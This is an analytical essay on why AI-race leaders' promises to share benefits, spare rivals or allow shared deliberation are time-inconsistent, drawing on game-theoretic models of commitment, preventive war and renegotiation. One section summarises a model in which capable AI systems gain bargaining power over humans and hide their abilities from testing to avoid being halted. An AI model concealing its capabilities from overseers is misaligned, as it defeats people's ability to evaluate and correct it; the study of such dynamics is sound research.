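# Time Inconsistency of Promises Made by Prospective Winners of the AI Race

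## What prospective winners promise, and why winning changes their reasons

Several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks, and some actors in other countries want to do the same. Whoever succeeds first may be far ahead of everyone else in wealth, science and military power. Some of the competing companies and states have said in advance what they would or would not do with such a lead.

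A prospective winner is a company or state that may be the first to hold AI powerful enough to dominate the others. It makes its promises while it still needs investors, staff, allies and the patience of its rivals, but has to keep them later, when it may need none of these. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when its maker announces it but no longer best when it is time to carry it out. There is a fairly simple argument that promises about winning the AI race are time-inconsistent.

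### Four kinds of promise

Some prospective winners promise to share the benefits. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Other promises are to spare rivals. In the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 statement with China, the United States pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could extend that assurance to a future in which it alone has powerful AI.

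A company can also promise to step aside. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, although Euronews (2026) reported that this promise is missing from the company's newer principles.

Finally, a prospective winner can promise to leave the large questions of value to later deliberation among many parties. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that key decisions about AI must be made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone.

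The large questions include how to divide the resources of space, which beings can suffer, and whether there are moral facts at all. Many people would rather not answer them yet. The research organisation behind Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes it as a widely held view that society should put off consequential or long-lasting agreements until it knows much more about the world after very powerful AI and has had time to reflect. (Forethought itself thinks that some bargains cannot wait.)

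The promise of shared deliberation matters more than the other three to anyone who wants to wait. People can press now for a contract that gives them a share of the profits, but if they want the moral questions left open, all they can write into a contract is that somebody will ask those questions later, when the winner is strongest. Waiting works if the winner then opens the deliberation. If it doesn't, the winner answers the questions alone, based on whatever views it happens to hold, and those who waited have given up their chance to bargain and got nothing in return. Forethought sketches a future like this, in which one great power pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate, and the losers are left with nothing.

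### How far ahead a winner could get

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get what it wants and no other actor can punish it. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, in which the holder can also keep that position indefinitely. They say AI might produce such an advantage through new weapons, devastating cyberattacks or expertly designed influence campaigns.

Experts disagree about whether any lead in AI could go that far. Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Dan Hendrycks with colleagues, among others, have claimed that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. Sceptics answer that the leader would have to meet a series of demanding technical conditions at once to bring the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible. They add that rivals might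 expect such a lead to be temporary, in which case a promise of restraint would only have to last until the rivals caught up.

The worry about promises applies even in less extreme cases. A company that has become hard to sue, or a state that has become expensive to sanction, has weaker reasons to keep its word than it had before. But the size of the lead matters, because ordinary penalties still have some effect on a winner that must fear what others can do to it.

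### When a pledge deserves belief

Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do, or not do, something in the future. Much of what prospective winners say does not meet this definition. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that major countries should not own AI and that it should be a force "for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). This is an opinion about how things ought to be, so China could hardly break it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hoped for a "global conversation" about how to govern AI systems and distribute their benefits fairly, but a hope does not oblige anyone to hold the conversation. The newest such statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), presents human control over the future as a core belief of the company.

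A credible commitment is a pledge that others have reason to believe. In game theory, that reason must be either that keeping the pledge will be in the pledger's interest when the time comes or that breaking it will be impossible. Good character or a solemn tone is not enough, though Patell and Guest allow that real governments sometimes believe each other on weaker grounds. Reneging means breaking a pledge after others have relied on it.

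### A small example

Suppose a company asks its partners for help, such as computing power and political backing, and promises to share its gains if it wins. The help is worth 20 to the company today. After victory, the company would lose 50 by keeping the promise, or 5 in reputation by breaking it. Assume for now that victory is certain and that the partners believe the promise.

| What the company does | Total, counted from the day of the promise | What is still at stake after victory |
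|---|---|---|
| Promises and keeps its word | 20 − 50 = −30 | −50 |
| Promises and reneges | 20 − 5 = 15 | −5 |
| Makes no promise | 0 | 0 |

If the company promises and then reneges, it ends up 15 ahead, whereas silence leaves it with nothing. After victory it already has the help, and keeping the promise would lose it 50 while reneging would lose it only 5, so it does better by 45 if it reneges. The partners can make the same calculation. They expect the company to break its promise once it wins, so they withhold their help, and the company never gets its 20. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the same kind of loss among the dangers in dealings between AI systems, and between AI systems and people, where parties that cannot make credible commitments may miss gains that both would have liked.

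If the company is certain to win, the promise is just a deception, because a company that meant to keep it would have done better to say nothing. Real races are uncertain, though. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of winning and gets the help whether it wins or loses. Keeping the promise now means an average loss of 15 (0.3 × 50), which is less than the 20 the help is worth. The company can therefore sincerely want to make the promise and plan to keep it. (With these numbers, that is true for any chance of winning below 40%.) But on the day it wins, it would still lose 50 by keeping its word and only 5 by breaking it. Even a sincere promise can therefore be time-inconsistent in the proper sense.

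The company would gain from a heavier penalty on itself. If the penalty for reneging were 60, the company would keep its word. The partners would know this and send their help, and at a 30% chance of winning the company would come out 5 ahead on average.

Winning tends to weaken the penalties for breaking a promise, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A sum of money that would deter the leader today may be trivial once AI has multiplied its economy. States can usually hold each other to their promises because they will deal with each other again and the injured side can retaliate, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care how the others treat it. It is also unclear that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if their own country profited. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain,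 since a winner may prefer being admired to ruling the world as a tyrant, but that it is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. The winner's goals may also change, through new leaders or new temptations, so partners who judge its present wishes accurately could still be wrong about what it will do later.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists first worked this out for personal consumption. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who decides today how to spread consumption over the coming years. He found that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. People give extra weight to pleasures that are close, and what is close changes as time passes. The plan survives only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a pleasure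 *t* years away has the weight *k* to the power *t*. Then the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, and there is no reason to revise. Everyone else can either precommit, by removing the later choice or arranging a penalty for their future selves, or settle for the best plan among those they will actually follow. The article opens with a passage from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

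Strotz's consumer can let down only himself, but Thomas Schelling applied the problem to dealings between people. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right gives a firm the power to make a promise, which it needs to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody lends to a firm that cannot be held to its debts. Schelling's example of someone without that power is a kidnapper's victim. The kidnapper would like to release the victim, and the victim would gladly swear never to inform the police, but they may find no way to make the oath binding.

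Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had realized as a graduate student that power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". In the AI race, this makes the prospect of a decisive advantage a handicap in bargaining. A company or state that expects to be beyond anyone's reach after winning is in the victim's position beforehand, because it may sincerely intend to keep its promises and still have no way to prove it.

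The standard treatment of this problem is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which considers governments that set policy over several periods. People's decisions today depend on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and a good plan takes this into account. Once people have made those decisions, the government's later choice can no longer affect them, so the policy that is then best generally differs from the planned one. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already done and that the government will choose later policies the same way. Such a policy is usually worse for everyone than a plan the government could bind itself to.

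One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government may announce that it will not protect any houses there. But people know that once the houses exist, the sensible thing is to build dams and levees, so they move in and the army engineers build them. The Nobel Foundation's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004) describes a closer parallel to the AI race, taken from tax policy. A government promises a tax cut to firms that invest. After they invest, it withdraws the cut, because it could use the revenue and the factories are already built. A winner's early partners are in the same position as those firms.

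Kydland and Prescott made clear that short-sightedness does not cause time inconsistency, since their policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stressed in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that the problem appears even when a government and its citizens want the same things. A prospective winner's interests do differ from its partners', so it faces both time inconsistency and an ordinary conflict of interest.

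Governments found a partial remedy for time inconsistency in inflation policy. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area handed monetary policy to independent central bankers and made price stability their legal objective. This works only as far as a finance minister who wants a little more inflation cannot simply overrule the law. It is much less clear what could similarly constrain an AI race winner with a decisive advantage.

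### Kept promises and good promises

Whether a winner will keep a pledge is a separate question from whether the pledge is good. Forethought asks first whether early agreements about the future are feasible, and only then whether they are desirable. Its main worry about desirability is that people would be making extremely consequential decisions before they are wise enough. Better enforcement does not solve that problem, and can make it worse by holding people to unwise decisions. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. The sales remained valid, and a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

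Strotz had already run into this difficulty when he asked whether people who can bind their future selves should be free to sell themselves into bondage for an immediate pleasure. He doubted that respecting a person's wishes could settle the matter, since the same person will want different things in ten years. He also thought that uncertainty explains why people don't precommit more often, because they will give something up to keep their options open. Altman makes a similar case for OpenAI, writing that the company must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more". That is reasonable for anyone making promises about a technology that nobody understands well, but a winner looking for a way out of its promises would say the same thing.

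So a winner who breaks a pledge has not necessarily acted badly, and making a pledge unbreakable helps only if its terms are good. A pledge of shared deliberation is less likely to lock in bad terms than a fixed division of resources, because it settles only who will decide. But someone still has to choose the participants in advance, and a mistake in that choice could be as hard to undo as any other.

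## Models of why a winner would break its word

Governments promise inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once a new product exists, though, the monopoly only keeps its price high, so the efficient policy is to withdraw the protection and let anyone make the product. Kydland and Prescott used patents as a second example alongside their flood plain, and noted that few people would seriously recommend withdrawing protection in this way. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the loss to buyers, and assume that the government will keep to that term.

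As with the flood plain, the policy that looks best afterwards differs from the best plan if people's early choices depend on what they expect later and also affect the result. Both are true in an AI race. Investors, staff and allies help a company partly because of what they expect after it wins, and their help affects whether it wins.

A government that cancelled patents it had granted would at least have to face courts, voters and the inventors whose work it will want next year, but states have no court above them to enforce the promises they make to each other.

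### When power is about to shift

War destroys things that both sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that states don't agree on the division a war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed that they may be unable to trust each other to keep such an agreement, even if they understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate. The rivals of a state with a decisive advantage would be in much the same position.

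*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a change in strength has to be before promises fail. In its model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, forever, and state 1 is about to become stronger. A benefit is worth only δ as much if it comes a year later, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). In any year *t*, either state can go to war and secure an expected amount, M₁(t) for state 1 and M₂(t) for state 2.

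To keep state 2 from attacking now, state 1 must offer it at least M₂(t). It can hand over this year's entire benefit, and it can promise part of the later ones. But it cannot believably promise to live on less than M₁(t+1), because next year it could get that much by force. If the most it can promise is too little, state 2 attacks while it still can, in what political scientists call a preventive war. This happens when

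δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger state 1 becomes, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.95, so that the whole stream is worth 20. State 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 today and 0.9 next year, when it has powerful AI, and war destroys a fifth of everything. If they fight today, state 1 can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4 and state 2 9.6. State 1 could expect 14.4 from a war next year. The left side of the condition is then 0.95 × 14.4 − 6.4 = 7.28 and the right side is 20 − 16 = 4, so state 2 attacks. If it waited, it would get at most 1 this year and 5.32 from all later years, a total of 6.32, which is less than 9.6.

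Both states would be better off splitting the 20, with 11 for state 2 and 9 for state 1, than going to war. State 1 would want that deal today, but nothing would hold it to a share worth 9 next year, when it could take 14.4.

If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, state 1's chance must rise by more than 0.25 in one period for war to occur, so a state whose chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6 can still buy off its rival. The speed of AI progress therefore matters as well as the size of the eventual lead, since a gain that would cause a war if it came in one year might not if it were spread over ten.

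Two states can't both dominate the world, but Powell argues that rivals could avoid war even over a prize that nobody can divide. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction, and both would prefer this to fighting. The obstacle is that whoever lost the draw could refuse to accept the result.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, sets out an objection to this kind of prediction from the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. A military build-up takes years to make a state stronger. If a stronger rival can see all of it, the rival can threaten to strike before the new weapons are ready, so the weaker state never starts.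 War then requires that some of the build-up stays hidden. The objection is stronger for nuclear programmes, which need large and slow construction, than for AI, where a rival may see the data centres but not what the models inside can do.

### Why the powerful cannot sell restraint

If a winner's rivals would lose more from its domination than it would gain, they might pay it to hold back. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. A political version would be reassuring about AI, because society would end up with efficient policies no matter who had power. *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains that this version fails because nobody can enforce a contract against those who control the enforcement.

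Suppose a ruler can seize 50 from the country's producers, who would lose 80 because the threat of seizure also discourages investment. Both sides would be better off if the producers paid the ruler 60 for a promise not to seize anything, but this bargain never happens because neither side can be held to it. If the producers pay first, the ruler can keep the 60 and seize the 50 as well. If they agree to pay afterwards, they can refuse unless the ruler keeps the power to force them, which is the power they wanted to remove. The ruler could instead step down in return for a pension, but the new rulers would have no reason to keep paying it.

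A prospective winner has the same trouble making a deal with its rivals to restrain itself, even if both sides want one. Acemoglu's argument also gives reason to doubt that a winner will give up power willingly once it has what it wants, because it would then depend on promises from others.

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the link between commitment and efficient bargains in the laboratory and confirmed it. However, participants cooperated more than the model predicted when they had little ability to commit, and less than predicted when they could commit well. Only large improvements in the ability to commit raised the total payoff significantly, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make winners trustworthy through many small reforms.

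### A game between a future winner and its rival

Patell and Guest adapted earlier models of military threats to the AI race. State A, for which they have the United States in mind, is going to get a decisive advantage. State B is a rival that could still start a preventive war. A is either restrained, which means that it would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive. A knows which it is, whereas B knows only the probability π that A is restrained. The game then has three moves:

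1. A pledges restraint and accepts a penalty *m* for breaking the pledge.
2. B sees *m* and decides whether to attack. If it does, each side loses *c* and the game ends.
3. If B has not attacked, A gets its decisive advantage and either dominates B or leaves it alone.

If A leaves B alone, both get 0, the value assigned to a peaceful future. If A dominates, B loses V_B, which is more than it would have lost in a war. A incurs a penalty *m* for dominating whether it is aggressive or restrained, but only an aggressive A gains V_D. Political scientists call this kind of pledge "tying hands" because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its word.

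The solution starts from the last move. If V_D is 100 and *m* is 20, an aggressive A gets 80 by dominating and 0 by keeping its word, so it dominates. B could foresee this if it knew that A was aggressive, but the pledge does not help it find out, because both kinds of state are willing to make a pledge that requires no sacrifice today.

If *m* is raised to 100, an aggressive A gets 0 whether or not it dominates. Patell and Guest assume that an indifferent state keeps its word, so B can safely hold back. (A penalty of 101 would make that assumption unnecessary.) In general, an equilibrium in which both kinds of state make and keep the pledge exists if and only if V_D ≤ *m*. An aggressive A has reason to volunteer for the penalty, because without it B attacks and A loses *c*. B never learns which kind of state A is, but the penalty restrains both kinds.

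Sunk costs, which A pays at once whatever it does later, work much less well. Governments use them to make threats believable. A state that mobilises its troops shows that it cares about a dispute, because a state that cared less would not accept the expense and danger. But when the message is a promise of restraint, an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. If war would cost each side 30, a restrained A will pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive A will pay up to 130, because avoiding the war saves it 30 and also gives it the chance to gain 100 later. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one.

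Paying in advance also does nothing to change A's mind later. An aggressive A that has not been attacked faces these choices:

| Arrangement | Payoff if it dominates | Payoff if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 for breaking the pledge | 80 | 0 |
| Penalty of 100 for breaking the pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Sunk cost of 20 | 80 | −20 |
| Sunk cost of 100 | 0 | −100 |

With a sunk cost, domination is always 100 better than restraint, however much A has already spent. The same is true of instalment costs, which A will have to pay no matter how it behaves, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. People should therefore be cautious about treating expensive good behaviour today as evidence of what a winner will do. Patell and Guest note that the money and research time a government might spend on getting AI systems to follow published rules would be a weak signal of restraint in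 any case, because an aggressive government also wants its AI systems to do as they are told. They allow that this spending could slightly increase the penalty for reneging, if voters resented the waste more than the broken promise. Deposits that A gets back only if it keeps its word are more useful, because they again make domination more expensive than restraint.

A penalty can separate honest states from dishonest ones in one case. An aggressive A may be afraid to leave its advantage unused, since B might later build powerful AI of its own. Call the cost of that fear *r*. If *r* is at least as large as the cost of war and the penalty *m* is at least V_D + *c*, the aggressive state prefers to refuse the pledge and fight immediately. With the numbers above, these thresholds are 30 for *r* and 130 for *m*. B then learns what kind of state A is, but if A is aggressive, B learns this through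 the war that B wanted to avoid.

A state with this fear need not be greedy. Powell describes how guarding forever against a rival can cost more than trying to eliminate it, and quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower about the Soviet Union. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that if the expense went on indefinitely, the country might have a duty to future generations to start a war "at the most propitious moment". A winner that had promised to spare its rivals could break its word for the same reason, believing it was acting responsibly.

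### Doubts, reputation and divided governments

The game deliberately assumes a hard case, in which B knows that A will get a decisive advantage and A knows that it can use the advantage without risk. Patell and Guest expect the real situation to be easier, because a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to use it for domination. They argue that the United States would then need only to reassure its rivals enough to make a preventive war look worse than waiting.

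Their payoffs give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose B loses 200 if A dominates it and 30 if they go to war, and the weak penalty stays at 20. If B is sure that A will get the advantage, it attacks whenever it thinks A is more than 15% likely to be aggressive (30/200). If B thinks A has only a 30% chance of getting the advantage, it holds back unless it thinks A is more than 50% likely to be aggressive.

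But this kind of doubt only keeps B from attacking. It doesn't make A more likely to keep a promise of restraint, because if A is aggressive and gains the advantage, it still prefers 80 to 0 and breaks its word. The doubt is enough to prevent a war, but not enough for someone who is relying on the winner to share its gains or open a shared deliberation.

The winner's own doubts about whether it would succeed are more useful for restraining it. Suppose an attempt at domination has a 0.6 probability of success, and A would gain 100 if it succeeded and lose 100 if it failed. The attempt is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, so a penalty of 20 is enough to deter it. A modest penalty can therefore restrain a winner that is far ahead but not certain to succeed.

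In the game, reputation is part of *m*. If its reputation is still worth 30 to the winner, other penalties need to add only 70. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which found that the prospect of reputational damage can make a state's assurances credible, although the experiment concerned East Asia, not a state too powerful for others to punish. Reputation can matter more when the winner will keep needing the people it made promises to, but capturing this effect requires a model of repeated dealings.

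It is also unrealistic to treat A as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how internal divisions can make a government or company quicker to betray others. A faction in power may prefer a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance after a victory. Whichever faction rules has to give the other a fifth of the country's resources. The country has a 90% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a tenth of everything. The ruling faction can then expect about 0.60 from war but only 0.50 from peace, even if the enemy surrenders *all* the disputed territory without a fight, so no offer can satisfy it. The leaders of a winning AI company or state could likewise have a private reason to renege if domination would protect their own positions.

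Divided power helps more when the people who don't gain from domination can block it. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, which would at least give members a chance to object. They warn that the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Most members of Congress might also never hear of a covert operation, because existing law lets a president withhold information about one from them indefinitely.

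### When the AI system gains the power

In all these models, the party that grows stronger is a state, a ruler or a faction. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models AI systems as that party. Many people hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they will keep needing each other. Mohseni models the two bargaining over one unit of resources and examines whether humans end up better off than they were before AI.

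Humans may not need the whole unit for that, because AI makes resources more productive in their hands. If it makes them five times as productive, then in the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, a fifth of the resources leaves humans as well off as before. An AI that does not care about humans will give up only as much as their cooperation is worth to it. If it could produce 70% as much without them, it will accept a human share of up to 0.3, so a good agreement is possible. It is not guaranteed, since an AI that bargains hard enough will give humans only what it takes to keep them working. If the AI could produce 90% as much without them, it will accept a human share of at most 0.1, and every agreement it would accept leaves humans worse off than before. Humans can get more if they can harm the AI when bargaining fails, but the same harm matters less to an AI that produces more.

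Mohseni then extends the model over time. After a first period, humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep their current terms, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger partner. They halt if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them. Sometimes they halt even though both sides would prefer some later division, because the AI cannot bind itself to that division. This is Powell's problem again, with halting development in place of preventive war. A device that committed the AI to later terms would solve it, but the device would have to bind an AI that may be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The terms also depend on who is stronger when the two sides settle them, so Mohseni advises building the device while humans can still halt development.

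Humans also have to know when halting is worthwhile. If they would halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means well. Mohseni finds that when hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, and humans learn nothing from testing. This is a problem for Debs and Monteiro's idea that rivals can stop a shift in power by watching it develop.

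An AI that cares about people could treat them well without any enforcement. Mohseni measures this care as the weight an AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goals, and finds that the weight required for good treatment approaches 100% as the AI becomes more capable. That result depends on the AI having insatiable goals, meaning that more resources are always worth a great deal to it. If its goals are easier to satisfy, moderate care can be enough. If it can get all it wants without taking what humans have, humans don't have to lose anything when it stops needing them. Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will become steadily less dependent on people.

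The model also applies to human winners. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. Being useful to them does not protect a group they can easily replace. When several identical groups can supply what the stronger party needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. A chipmaker without competitors could therefore hold a winning AI company to its promises for longer than the company's many small investors could.

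## Repeated dealings and renegotiation: when a promise can enforce itself

If an AI company breaks a promise to its chipmaker, the chipmaker can refuse the next order, so the company may keep its word only because it wants the chips. A pledge is self-enforcing if its maker prefers to keep it at every later moment, without a court or other outside enforcer. The prospect of future dealings can create that preference, even between states. But the threat of a refused order stops working if the company no longer needs the chipmaker, and it may not work even before then, because the chipmaker might rather forgive a broken promise than lose a customer.

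### How future dealings deter cheating

Suppose a leading AI company and a partner deal with each other repeatedly. In each round, both decide at the same time whether to cooperate (keep their promises) or defect. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Company defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The company and its partner each get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they met only once, both would defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

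If the two companies expect to keep meeting, both can threaten to defect forever once either cheats. As in Powell's model, a payoff one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is the discount factor. A company that cheats gains 1 now, by getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 2. The later losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). They at least equal the gain if δ is at least 1/2, so a company that patient keeps its word, provided that it believes the threat.

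The threat is hard to believe if the two sides can talk. After cheating once, the company can suggest that they forget it and cooperate again. Both would then get 2 a round instead of 1, so the partner would gain by agreeing. A company that expects to be forgiven will cheat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that it is inconsistent to believe that two parties can cooperate but would give up cooperation forever because one of them cheated once.

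### A punishment that the wronged party wants

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if its punishments would really happen, because the wronged party would not agree to waive them. The prisoner's dilemma has a simple punishment like this. After cheating, the company must do one round of penance, in which it cooperates while the partner defects. The partner gets 3 and the company gets 0, and then both return to cooperation. If the company asks for forgiveness, the partner refuses, because forgiving would give it 2 in that round instead of 3. (In lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006), students have to find a solution for these same payoffs in which the parties never both defect.)

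The company also has to prefer keeping its word to cheating and then doing penance. Over two rounds it gets 2 + 2δ if it keeps its word and 3 + 0 if it cheats, and its later payoffs are the same either way. It therefore keeps its word only if δ is at least 1/2.

A cheater could also refuse to do penance. Defecting again would get it 1 instead of 0, but it would then have to restart the penance and get 0 in the next round instead of 2. So it accepts the penance under the same condition, that δ is at least 1/2.

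One round of penance therefore requires no more patience than the threat to defect forever. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) showed that this holds for the prisoner's dilemma in general. Farrell and Maskin call this case atypical, because in most games the possibility of renegotiation reduces how much players can cooperate.

They also give a test that works for other games with patient players. For each party that might cheat, there must be a punishment that leaves the cheater with less than the agreement promised, however the cheater responds, and gives the other party at least as much as the agreement did. Penance passes, since a cheater facing a partner who defects can get at most 1, less than 2, and the partner gets 3. A fine that a winning AI company had to pay to the partners it cheated could also pass. An embargo that hurt the partners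 as much as the company would fail, because the partners would soon want to lift it.

Very unequal bargains often fail this test. Farrell and Maskin considered two firms that agree to keep prices high. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any division of the profits that leaves each with something. With renegotiation, each firm needs almost a third of the profits if the firms compete on price, and more than a ninth if they compete on quantity. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose from any punishment its rival would want to carry out. So if a likely winner insists on taking nearly everything, its rivals may have little reason to keep their side of the deal.

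Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions were right for three or more parties, because some of the parties could make a separate deal. This matters for a promise of shared deliberation, which a winner would owe to a great many people. The winner might only have to satisfy the few who could still hurt it.

### Two definitions of renegotiation-proof

Farrell and Maskin consider plans that specify what each party will do after anything that might happen, and that neither party ever gains by abandoning alone. Such a plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if what it prescribes at one point is never better for both parties than what it prescribes at another. A plan that punishes cheating with permanent mutual defection fails this test, because both parties would rather return to the part of the plan where they cooperate. Penance passes, because the wronged party would be worse off going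 straight back to cooperation.

This test is easy to pass. A plan in which two parties defect in every round, whatever happens, passes because it contains nothing better for them to switch to. A plan is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it passes this test and the parties would never both prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Penance also passes this stronger test, since nothing else the company and its partner could do would be better for both. Some games have no plan that passes it, including the one in which two patient firms compete on price.

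In *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same weak condition, which they called internal consistency. Farrell and Maskin's strong definition rejects a plan if another weakly renegotiation-proof plan would be better for both parties. Bernheim and Ray instead compare whole sets of plans, and a set can survive this objection if it beats the rival set in turn, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. At least one set survives in every game. The reasoning is that parties who are supposed to carry out a punishment may resist a tempting alternative because they doubt that it would last. But Farrell and Maskin point out that parties may not find this convincing, especially if the alternative would also survive the test.

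Both definitions assume that once the parties agree on a new plan, the old one has no force. Farrell and Maskin describe a 1988 model by de Marzo that drops this assumption and lets any party insist on returning to the original plan at any time, which makes harsher punishments credible again. A court or constitution that any injured party could invoke might make such punishments credible for a broken promise about AI, as long as the winner still obeyed it.

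### When the partner may lose its power to punish

So far, we have assumed that the partner can always punish cheating in the next round. This may not hold if the company is about to win the AI race. Let *q* be the probability that a partner who can punish now will still be able to in the next round. Assume that after the partner loses this power, the company's payoffs no longer depend on its past behavior.

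Cheating still gains the company 1 immediately. It costs 2 in the next round, but only if the partner can still impose the penance, so the expected cost is 2δ*q*. The company keeps its word if

δ*q* ≥ 1/2.

A cheater deciding whether to accept its penance makes the same comparison. If δ is 0.9, *q* must be at least about 0.56. A longer penance would not lower this threshold, because a cheater can always secure a payoff of 1 per round by defecting.

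A decisive advantage leaves the partner with no chance of punishing the company next round (*q* = 0), and then no amount of patience will make the company keep its promise. But the company will cheat earlier, while its partner is still strong, if it thinks *q* is only one half. People who rely on a prospective winner's promise should therefore expect the company to break it before anyone has won.

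The length of a round, meaning the time between cheating and being punished, also matters. Suppose δ is 0.9 per year and the partner has a 50% chance of losing its power in any given year. If it takes a year to discover and punish a cheat, δ*q* is 0.45 and the promise fails. If it takes three months, δ is about 0.97 per round and *q* is about 0.84, so δ*q* is about 0.82 and the promise holds comfortably. Quick detection can therefore make up for a fast-moving race, as long as *q* does not fall to zero all at once.

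The assumption that past conduct stops mattering may be slightly too pessimistic, since Patell and Guest expect even a winner to care somewhat about its reputation. Suppose the company would still lose *R* in the next round if it broke its promise. If *q* is zero, it keeps the promise when δ*R* is at least 1, which is the one-shot rule that the penalty must be at least as large as the gain.

### Debtors who no longer need their lenders

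A promise-breaker can escape punishment without becoming powerful. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) showed this for countries that borrow abroad. Many economists had thought that countries repay foreign loans to protect their reputation, because a defaulter would find it hard to borrow again. Access to loans is valuable mainly because it lets a country keep up its spending in bad years and repay in good ones.

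Bulow and Rogoff (1988) gave the full proof in a working paper with the same title. Suppose lenders can punish a defaulter only by refusing it new loans. The defaulter can still hold money in foreign banks and buy prepaid insurance against bad years. So it waits until its debt is as high as it will ever get relative to the value of its future income, then stops repaying and invests the money abroad instead. With these savings as collateral, it can buy at least as much protection as the loans gave it and have money left over. For example, a country that owes a constant 100 at 5% interest has to pay 5 every year to keep its good reputation. If it defaults and saves the first 5, it has a small reserve and another 5 to use in every later year. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend on reputation alone.

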